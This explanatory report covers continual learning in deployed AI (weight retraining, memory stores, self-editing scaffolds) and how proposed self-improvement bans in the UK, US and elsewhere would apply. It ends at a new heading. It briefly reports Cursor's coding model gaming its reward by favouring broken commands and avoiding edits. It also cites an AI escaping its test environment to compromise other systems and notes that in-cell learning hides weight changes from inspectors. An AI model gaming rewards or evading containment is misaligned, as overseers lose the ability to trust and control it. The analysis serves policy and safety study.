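# Continual learning, persistent memory and self-rewriting agents under bans on self-modifying AI

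## In what ways can an AI system change after it is released?

Continual learning is the branch of AI research that studies systems that keep acquiring knowledge or skills after release. Researchers have worked on it for decades, mostly with small experimental models, but commercial products now change in use as well. Some developers retrain their models on records of customer conversations. Some products save notes and read them back weeks later, and some agents edit the instructions and program code they run on. A proposed self-improvement ban would forbid AI systems to improve themselves or other AI systems, either outright or without human approval. Depending on its wording, it might cover all of these products or almost none. What the products share is adaptation, a neutral term for any lasting change in how a deployed system behaves, wherever in the system the change occurs.

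### Weights, training and ordinary use

Most current AI systems are built on a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the model outputs for a given input. Developers set the weights through training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, either by training it on smaller, specialised datasets or by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones.

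Ordinary use, which engineers call inference, does not change a model's weights. The model uses them to turn a user's text into an answer. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not alter them either. In this sense a released model is frozen, and Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of 27 October 2026, still describes deployed language models as "largely static".

Developers freeze models partly because continuing to train them works badly. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes the main obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that keeps training on new material gets worse at old tasks because the new training overwrites the weights it relied on for them. Cost is another reason, and protecting the model from its users is a third. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, if every piece of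 user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time.

A released model stays frozen only between versions. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how developers keep a model current through repeated rounds of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) and by connecting it to outside databases, without repeating the full pre-training. Transformer's article therefore goes too far when it claims that developers must retrain a model on everything it has already learned to update it.

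### Learning that ends with the conversation

A model whose weights are frozen can still learn during a conversation. If a user shows it three examples of an invented notation, it will usually produce a correct fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning. It needs no training, because the examples sit in the context window, the stretch of text the model processes at one time, and influence each answer. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) found that the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, process such examples in a way that amounts to an implicit change in the weights of one layer. The stored weights do not change, though, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context window.

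Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. They also describe it more precisely in terms of update frequency, the number of times a component changes per unit of time. The attention layers, which relate the words of the current text to one another, are at one extreme because their contents change constantly and disappear when the text ends. The feedforward layers, which hold what the model learned in pre-training, have a frequency of zero. A standard transformer has no components with frequencies between these two.

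Context windows have grown to hold up to about two million tokens (word fragments), or some 25 novels. Whatever the window's size, a correction given in one conversation reaches no other user and is lost when the conversation closes, so in-context learning alone is not adaptation. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) likewise limits the term "self-evolving agent" to agents that undergo a persistent change that affects how they act later, which following an instruction for the moment does not produce.

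### Where a lasting change can sit

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Gao and colleagues write an agent as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W), simplified here to the single-agent case. Γ is the architecture, meaning the order in which the parts run; ψ is the underlying model; C is its context, which includes prompts and memory; and W is its set of tools. Self-evolution is a function f(Π, τ, r) = Π′ that takes the current system, a record τ of what it did and feedback r, and returns a changed system. Any of the four parts may change.

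Practitioners use a coarser division. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), a blog post from LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, separates the model, the "harness" of code and fixed instructions around it, and the configurable context outside the harness. The division that matters for a ban is similar. A change can be in the weights, in a memory store (text or data that a system saves in one session and reads in later ones) or in the scaffold (the prompts, tools and program code that turn a model into an agent).

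The last two overlap. Chase's example is OpenClaw, an agent that updates a file named SOUL.md over time. The file is saved text, like any memory, but it also configures the agent as a prompt would. A rule that treated memories leniently and prompts strictly would need to specify which of the two this file counts as.

#### The weights

The developer normally starts a weight change, or a business customer does so through a fine-tuning service such as Google's for its Gemini models. An online weight update occurs when the operator repeatedly retrains a deployed model on data from its own use. The update lasts until later training overwrites it, and it affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, unlike a note saved in one user's account. A company could train different weights for each customer, but Chase reports that most train them for the agent as a whole.

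Such a change is hard to undo because a network spreads what it has learned across many weights, so an engineer cannot simply find one bad lesson and delete it. The dependable remedy is to restore an earlier saved version, which also discards anything useful the network has learned since.

Adapters avoid much of this trouble. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model and can later remove. Transformer's article compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a more unusual method. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values, so each stored value stands for a small interval of possible ones. In-cell learning moves the weights only inside those intervals. Rounding the altered weights again gives back exactly the released file, so an inspector who compared only the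 rounded weights with the release would find no difference. The operator can withdraw the update by subtracting it. The update can still have a large effect on behaviour. In a test on obscure facts, the updated model answered 78 to 88% of the questions that the released model could not.

#### The memory store

A system with a memory store saves notes to a file or database. In a later session, software retrieves the notes relevant to the task and places them in the context window, where the frozen model reads them like any other text. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) built such a store for agents that otherwise solve familiar problems from scratch. Their software condensed each episode and feedback on how it went into short, plain-language rules, and success rates rose as the store filled. A memory store that holds reusable procedures or code is called a skill library.

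A user can ask an AI system to remember something, or the system can save information without being asked. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process in ChatGPT, called "dreaming", that automatically picks useful information out of a user's chat history. Anthropic also uses this name for a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memory. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the developer decides whether the new memories take effect immediately or only after a person reviews them.

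Most memory stores belong to one user, team or company, which limits how far a change spreads, but this limit is a design choice. Anthropic's process can pool lessons across agents. Notes can also move between different models. When Tablan and Taylor swapped the stores that Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 had built, each model did better than it had with no memory. Both researchers work for The Memory Company, so they have a stake in the result, but it is unsurprising because the lessons are written in ordinary language.

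Memories last until someone deletes them or the system revises them. Deleting a single file is simple, but a consumer product may store the same fact in several places. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that they should also clear the fact from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Anthropic's "Dreaming" feature makes a whole round of changes easier to reverse. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it reads the existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store and leaves the original intact.

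#### The scaffold

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a scaffold around a Claude model, and either can change without the other. Engineers usually make the changes, but they can also have an agent do it. In the loop Chase describes, an agent attempts a batch of tasks, software scores the attempts and saves the logs, and a coding agent reads the logs and suggests changes to the scaffold's code. Scaffold rewriting is when an agent changes its own prompts, tools or code in this way while its weights stay fixed.

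An edit to the scaffold lasts until the next edit. The edit affects every user if the agent changes the shared code, but only one user if it changes a private copy. An engineer can undo the edit by restoring the previous files, if someone kept them and the agent could not alter the backups.

Gradient Flow's newsletter survey *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes changes to memories and instructions as comparatively easy to make, inspect and reverse, and routine weight updates as harder. This is a fair description of the engineering, but a poor guide to how much a change matters. A one-line edit may alter an agent's behaviour more than a night of retraining, and reversibility helps only if somebody notices that a change needs reversing.

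A system can also move what it has learned from one part of itself to another. The "sleep" method of Behrouz and colleagues periodically moves recent, short-lived knowledge into longer-lasting weights, then has the model generate its own practice material and train on it without human supervision. They argue that the distinction between training and use disappears for such a system. It would then be hard to tell when a rule that covered only training applied.

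### Four cases

Four invented systems make the differences concrete.

A support assistant answers questions for an online shop. Customers rate their chats, and every night an automatic job retrains the assistant's weights on the well-rated ones. By morning, all customers get the new version. The shop's engineers approved the job when they set it up, and nobody reviews the individual updates.

The coding agent works for a team of programmers, and its weights never change. It saves notes on the team's code and turns procedures that succeeded into reusable skills, deciding for itself what to keep. Later sessions use the same notes and skills, no matter which programmer starts them. Anyone on the team can open the files and delete an entry.

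The self-editing agent solves programming problems and is allowed to change its own prompts, tools and code. It proposes an edit, runs the edited version on a fixed set of test tasks, and keeps the edit only if the score rises. Then it tries another. The weights stay fixed, and no person reads an edit before it takes effect.

The fault detector is a small network attached to a camera in a factory. Whenever the factory starts a new product line, an engineer collects pictures of good and defective items, retrains the network, checks the results and switches it on. Similar products exist. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added a feature for adapting its deep learning software to changing production environments.

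Retraining alters the weights of both the fault detector and the support assistant, but the two differ in how changes are approved. An engineer authorises every change to the fault detector, while one approval covers hundreds of later updates to the support assistant. The coding agent and the self-editing agent decide the content and timing of their own changes. Gao and colleagues emphasise this question of who decides, which they call the "locus of autonomy". They describe learning as passive when outside data or schedules alone trigger it, and active when the system initiates it. By this definition, the fault detector and the support assistant are passive learners, although the support assistant may drift further from its released version in a month than the coding agent does in a year.

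*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes an agent that modifies another system's behaviour from one that updates its own parameters. If the coding agent were asked to retrain the fault detector, one AI system would be improving another, and neither would be improving itself.

### Why self-improvement worries people

The worry is that an improved system may be better at making the next improvement. I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument does not show that the gains from every such loop grow without limit. If each round of improvement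 yields half the gain of the round before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, but if each yields a tenth more than the last, the total grows without limit. The worry depends on whether a change makes the system better at producing further changes, and the four cases differ widely in this respect. A fault detector that learns to spot scratches on a new kind of bottle is no better at retraining fault detectors, whereas an agent that edits its own code may well become better at editing code. This leaves open which of the four a ban should cover.

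## What do the proposed bans on self-improving AI say?

None of the proposed bans on self-improving AI is law yet. They range from a short principle that scientists agreed on in Beijing to a British bill of 42 sections with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. Some would outlaw systems that can improve themselves, even if they never do. Others would outlaw the act of improving an AI system, limit the computing power that developers may spend on it, or ban part of the research.

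### The Beijing red line and its successor

The oldest of the texts is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risks from AI. An international group of scientists issued it in Beijing on 11 March 2024. The statement is not binding, but it lists five "red lines" that the scientists wanted governments to enforce. The first rules out any system that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a system that trained its own successor would cross it even if it never changed itself.

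The wording is "able to", so a system that could improve itself would be in breach even if it never had. "Improve" has no qualifier and the clause has no exemptions, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. A person must both approve the improvement and assist with it. The scientists placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a line. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a modern agent cannot improve itself even slightly. The scientists seem to have known that the wording was unfinished, because they called for work on ways to make the red lines testable before any system came close to crossing them.

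In September 2025 two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, brought *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* (2025), known in English as the Global Call for AI Red Lines, to the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The call urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but the signed text does not specify any. Self-improvement appears only in the accompanying Q&A, as an example of a possible rule, and the organisers say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular red line.

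The example would prohibit the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit it to Chinese and American scientists. It closely resembles the Beijing clause, with two differences that would matter to anyone running a product that learns. It covers self-improvement only when the improvement is significant, which might exempt a support assistant whose nightly update barely changes its performance. It also requires only human authorisation, whereas the Beijing clause requires human help as well. The organisers leave scientists and diplomats to define every red line exactly in later talks.

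Both texts regulate the ability to self-improve, which is hard to attribute to a model alone. A good coding model can edit the scaffold it runs in only if an engineer gives it write access to those files. On one reading, withholding access makes the system incapable of improving itself, so the operator complies. On another, the model still has the skill and anyone who obtains a copy can grant it access, so the developer was in breach from the day training finished. The second reading could outlaw most capable coding models, including those that never change after release.

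### "No AIs improving AIs"

ControlAI, a non-profit, campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The first phase of its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, which has no legal force, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One condition of that phase is that no AIs improve other AIs. This rule would cover a coding agent that retrains somebody's fault detector and leaves itself unchanged, a case the Beijing wording misses. The plan would also ban systems that can escape their environments, require models to be bounded and predictable, and make developers obtain licences for models above a certain size. National regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

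When ControlAI announced the plan online, one reader objected that this condition was not worth including. The reader argued that it addressed few dangers the other conditions did not already cover, and that it would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful.

AI companies already use AI to write code, help design chips, run evaluations and grade the answers of models being trained. They also train small models on the output of larger ones. A rule against all of this would change how every developer works. If the rule covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, nearly all of these practices could continue. A company could comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposed, which might slow an aggressive developer very little.

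ControlAI replied that the detailed policy is narrower than the slogan. It applies only to "found systems", AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, such as by training a neural network, and excludes software that people write by hand. ControlAI argued that this definition limits the rule to a very small subset of AI activity and leaves most innocuous software unaffected. The counterargument was that the rule is still onerous, because optimisation also produced the weights of ChatGPT and nearly all of today's other useful AI systems.

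The rejoinder is right about the category, because "found systems" separates neural networks from spreadsheets and compilers, which nobody had proposed to ban. But the rule would forbid using a found system only to improve an AI, so it wouldn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT to translate a letter. It would restrict people who build AI products, and how much would depend mostly on the meaning of "improve".

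Under this definition, an engineer who retrains a fault detector on new photographs is not using one AI to improve another, because the program that adjusts the weights is hand-written. If a language model had chosen or labelled the photographs, the retraining would probably count as one AI improving another.

### The British bill

ControlAI later turned its aims into a bill. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks.

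The clauses described here come from the May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill's central definition seems to have changed little by September. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a version in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that differs from the draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities".

Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligent system would be capable of improving itself, but ControlAI's draft bill never uses the term self-improvement. Section 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour, in response to inputs or changes in its environment, "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". Adaptation therefore brings a product within the bill but is not itself an offence. The adaptation doesn't have to be a lasting change. Even a chatbot with frozen weights adapts in this sense, since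 its replies depend on inputs that no developer foresaw. Section 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

#### Dangerous skills

ControlAI supplemented this core with restrictions on "precursors". Section 5 lists four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and other resources, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill without meaningful human direction.

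Section 7 makes it an offence to intentionally do something designed to materially improve a precursor skill, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of helping to develop superintelligence. An individual could face life imprisonment, and a company a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Someone who acted intentionally could not defend themselves by arguing that the work had benefits, that it followed a voluntary code of practice, or that it was secondary to research with another purpose.

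Section 8 could apply to improvements that nobody planned. If a person's activities result in a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court must presume that the activities carried a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence. Suppose a company retrained its AI sales assistant every night on successful conversations, and the assistant became much better at manipulating people into harmful decisions. The court would have to presume that the retraining carried that risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company gave the risk less thought than a reasonable person would have, or went ahead despite the risk when a reasonable person would not have.

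Much depends on the word "material", but the draft defines it only for section 13, where an improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase. The far more serious offence in section 7 refers back to section 5, which does not define the word.

#### Automated research

Sections 6 and 14 come closest to a ban on self-improvement. Section 14 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in an "accelerant", and the only accelerant the Home Secretary would have to specify is automated AI research and development. Section 6 describes this as the objective of enabling AI systems, acting with "material autonomy", to carry out AI research and development to a substantial extent. Its examples include designing, training, testing and optimising AI systems or their components, generating data to improve them, and modifying their feedback or self-correction mechanisms.

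A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals or methods of the work, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The offence carries the same penalties as developing superintelligence. ControlAI set no minimum size for the system or the company, so a student's experiment could qualify as easily as a large developer's. The self-editing agent, which rewrites and tests its own code while nobody reads the edits, fits this wording closely if a court treats prompts and tools as components of an AI system.

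#### Routine training

Section 13 covers the ordinary ways deployed models change. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions for developers, including steps to stop "training, fine-tuning, reinforcement, or other optimisation processes" from rewarding precursor skills. Nothing limits these processes to the period before release, so the rules could apply to a nightly update. The burden the rules impose must be proportionate to the risk, so it should be light for a factory camera.

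Section 29 contains a separate power over systems already in use. If a precursor skill in an operator's system reached or approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order the operator to stop or restrict the system for up to six months at a time, even if the operator had broken no rule. This is one of the few provisions in the proposals that would plainly cover a system that became dangerous through what it learned after release.

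### Bills in the United States

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The sponsors' summary has no clause on self-improvement, but it covers changing systems through its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence as any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" cognitive abilities at or above the human level in a wide range of tasks. The definition also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

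The words "can easily be modified" extend the ban to what a system could do after a change, without specifying who makes the change. The ban would cover a model that a customer could bring over the threshold with a week of fine-tuning, as well as one that could cross it by editing its own scaffold. The summary does not define "easily", and a modification that was difficult when the developer released the model could become easy with new techniques.

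The bill's threshold for superintelligence is also low. A system need only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that the leading models already qualify. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies the "corporate death penalty". The bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and review processes in place. The regulator would then monitor the most capable systems, known as frontier systems, throughout their life cycle.

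Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve, which usually means that each improvement helps to produce the next. It would also ban models that independently alter their basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would stay in force until the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency had approved the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports these main terms from a summary Khanna gave to the broadcaster CNBC.

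This proposal focuses more than the others on what a system does to itself. Its second part applies even if the system becomes no more capable, as when an agent edits its own shutdown script. That part should also be easier to enforce, because an inspector can compare two versions of a shutdown script. To show that self-improvement was recursive, the inspector would have to trace how one change contributed to the next.

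Khanna's proposed agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license their training and deployment, and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of California bills, introduced on 7 December, that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the same day, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may devote to recursive self-improvement. Their Keeping Human Control of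 AI Act would apply to the five fastest-moving companies. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and the companies would need independent verification of their monthly safety reports.

A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement only loosely limits the amount, because a company that doubled its total computing power could also double what it used for self-improvement. Officials would also have to decide which computing counts. If an AI system wrote the training code for a new model, they might count the whole training run, or only the much smaller computation that went into writing the code. The shop with the support assistant would have nothing to report.

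### A treaty on computation and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has drafted an international treaty that goes further than any of these bills but has no legal force. MIRI's researchers believe developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and they want to postpone it until someone can. The version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, opens by committing states not to develop superintelligence "by any means". States would also forbid activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to get there.

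MIRI turned this aim into limits on training and research. Its draft defines training as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. States would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model. An international authority could allow exceptions in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The limits apply whether or not the system improves, and whether a person or the system itself decided on the change. An online weight update counts as training, however small. Saving a note or editing a prompt does not optimise parameters, so the computing limits do not cover it.

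The restriction on research is the more radical part. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends it by citing a single 2017 paper describing an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial hardware. If a later discovery made powerful AI trainable on widely available consumer hardware, governments could prevent superintelligence only through far more onerous measures, and those would fail sooner. MIRI therefore wants to stop research into more powerful and efficient algorithms, and describes the need for this as very bad news. A critic of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* similarly argued that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms.

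The treaty would probably restrict research on continual learning well before it restricted everyday use. A shop could keep retraining its assistant every night, because each update is far too small to reach the limit. But a researcher who found a way to learn ten times as much from each update might be breaking the law, because that is a more efficient algorithm.

### A bill that only measures

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (Whitesides, 2026) would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to assess trends in AI capabilities. It would not ban anything. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives at the end of August 2026. MeriTalk reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do the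 work and would track how well AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves.

The bill would also set terms for the agreements under which developers let the government test frontier systems before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a summary of the bill, developers would have to disclose specific metrics, their methods, estimates of unsupervised use, and an explicit evaluation of the system's autonomous abilities. These terms apply to companies that take part in government testing, and the bill would not stop any company from building anything.

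Whitesides's office explained the bill's purpose in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. It said that the largest developers increasingly use their own AI systems to run experiments, write code and drive research, and that the public does not always see the most advanced systems. It also cited an incident from the previous month, in which an AI system broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's systems.

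There is a good case for measuring first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a significant security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause in development. Words such as "significant" and "material" are used in place of thresholds that nobody has yet worked out, and a few years of consistent measurements could help set them. The case against is that measurements alone do not stop anything, and a few years may be too long to wait. The bill's testing agreements also cover systems only before release, so they would not record what an agent learned in its first six months of work.

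### What each text regulates

None of the wording that sponsors have published mentions saved memories or skill libraries. The British draft and the MIRI treaty mention fine-tuning, though, and neither limits this to fine-tuning done before release. The table sorts the main proposals by whether they regulate an act, a capability, an amount of computing or a field of research.

| Text | Status | What it regulates | What triggers it | Reach over a released system |
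|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Scientists' statement, 2024 | Capability | Ability to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | No mention of learning after deployment |
| Global Call | Civil-society appeal, 2025; the rule is only an example | Capability | Ability to improve itself significantly without authorisation | No mention of learning after deployment |
| *A Narrow Path* | Campaign plan, 2024 | Act | A "found system" improves another AI | Depends on whether an AI makes the change |
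| ControlAI's UK bill | Private member's bill, September 2026; no government support | Act and capability | AI research by autonomous systems; material improvement in dangerous skills | Precautions for fine-tuning; emergency orders to operators |
| Sanders and Casar | Federal bill, unveiled September 2026 | Capability | Human-level performance across many tasks, now or after an easy modification | Monitoring at all stages of the life cycle |
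| Khanna's bill, as Stan reports it | Federal bill, planned as of September 2026 | Act | Recursive self-improvement; changes to its own objectives or controls | Covers a system's changes to its own controls |
| Bonta and Becker's bill, as The San Francisco Focal reports it | California bill, December 2026 | Quantity of computing | Share of computing power spent on recursive self-improvement | Only for the five fastest-moving companies |
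| MIRI treaty on If Anyone Builds It | Non-profit's draft | Quantity of computing and field of research | Training above set limits; research into better algorithms | Further training counts; notes and prompt edits do not |
| Whitesides | Federal bill, August 2026 | Nothing; it measures a capability | Participation in government testing | Testing agreements cover the period before release |

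## Does retraining a model on its users' data count as self-modification?

The online shop retrains its support assistant each night on the assistant's own conversations, which changes its weights. Whether this counts as self-modification depends largely on who decides what the assistant learns. In the simplest method, engineers choose the data, the schedule and the calculation, and the model contributes only its past replies. By contrast, in an experiment from November 2026, a model diagnosed a fault in its own answers and wrote new values into its weights to correct the fault.

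### From a customer's rating to new weights

In an online weight update, the operator first saves each question, the model's reply and what the user did next, then converts these records into a training signal, which may be a score or an example of a good reply. The shop keeps only the chats its customers rated well.

A program then measures how far the model is from producing those replies. Engineers call this measure the loss. For n well-rated replies y, each to a question x, a common choice is

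L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and p is the probability that the model gives to each reply. The loss falls as the replies become more probable. The program next computes the gradient, ∇L, which shows for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight a small step the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step, and a night's training takes many steps on successive batches of chats. Training makes well-rated replies more likely, whatever the reason for the rating. If customers give top marks to chats that ended in undeserved refunds, the assistant will learn to give such refunds.

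A careful operator then tests the new version on questions kept out of the training data and releases it only if it does at least as well as the old one. The operator also saves the old weights as a checkpoint to reload if complaints come in.

Many operators train an adapter instead of the full set of weights. The usual type, called LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Some operators merge each adapter into W before they train the next one, which leaves no separate part to remove. A rule that treated adapters leniently because they are removable would have to require operators to keep them separate.

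### Why new lessons damage old ones

An operator that retrains its model every night has to contend with catastrophic forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how fast it happens. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty of them, one after another.

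The researchers compared two ways of teaching. One repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model taught by repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for the model taught with varied examples.

Whether the model retained an old fact depended on how the researchers taught it later ones. In a separate test, they taught it one fact and then ten more. The model still answered 44 to 48% of questions about the first fact when the later ten came with varied examples, but only 8 to 9% when they came as repeated statements. The way they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. An operator could therefore prepare its data well for months and lose much of the benefit through a few poorly prepared updates.

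Forgotten facts also left traces. When the model failed every question about a fact it had been taught by repetition, it typically still kept 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the statement of that fact. An inspector who relied on questions would wrongly conclude that the fact was gone, so overwriting a bad lesson is no substitute for restoring a checkpoint.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (July 2026 version) reported that no remedy the researchers tried kept earlier facts reachable. Putting a forgotten fact back into the prompt raised accuracy on questions about it to 77–80%, and the study concluded that context is more reliable than weights for facts that must survive later training. The study tested small models learning isolated facts. A shop's assistant would probably forget less, because customers ask many of the same questions every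 week.

### Live reinforcement learning

Unlike the shop's job, which copies good replies, reinforcement learning scores whatever the model produces and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor, which sells a programming editor with built-in AI models, uses it to train its coding model, Composer, on live use, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. The speed helps because training is less noisy when the data come from the same version that is being updated.

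Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Edits by the updated model survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor had earlier used the technique on the model that suggests code as a programmer types, with a larger effect. It reports that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These changes improve the model for all users, so the company would struggle to describe them as personalisation.

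The engineers choose the reward but cannot foresee everything it will encourage. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training then favoured broken commands on tasks that the model was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted against it. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no reward for code it had not written. Staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with when the model works with live users than in a simulated test. That is plausible for broken commands but less so for an extra question, which looks like diligence. Neither the engineers nor the users chose these habits, and nor in any useful sense did the model, which had no control over the data, the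 reward or the schedule.

Smaller developers can now buy or build a similar loop. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a continual learning service that connects to an existing agent with one line of code. While the model serves users, a second process trains an adapter on recent conversations and loads each new version straight into the live server. The system keeps every conversation for a limited number of updates, because nobody can rerun a conversation with a real customer to get more data. The published procedure has no test between the training step and the live server.

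In the trial, Qwen3-8B had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting its attacks as the defence improved. Across 100 scenarios, the untrained model resisted 27.2% of the time. Adding examples from earlier scenarios to its context did not help (24.1%). The best version of CLaaS reached 75.2%, but that score includes scenarios it had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet trained on, it averaged 61.2%, against 28.3% for examples in context. It also forgot less: its performance on earlier scenarios fell 4.2 points from its best, compared with 8.9. One of the weaker variants became unstable when it reused old conversations for too long.

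Changing the weights worked better than adding to the context in this trial, but O'Neill and colleagues found the reverse. This is probably because the trial taught a single habit, resisting manipulation, which every scenario reinforced, while theirs taught twenty unrelated facts that interfered with one another. If so, retraining on user data is better at changing a model's behaviour than at adding to its knowledge, which weakens an operator's defence that it is merely keeping the model's information up to date.

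### Models that teach themselves

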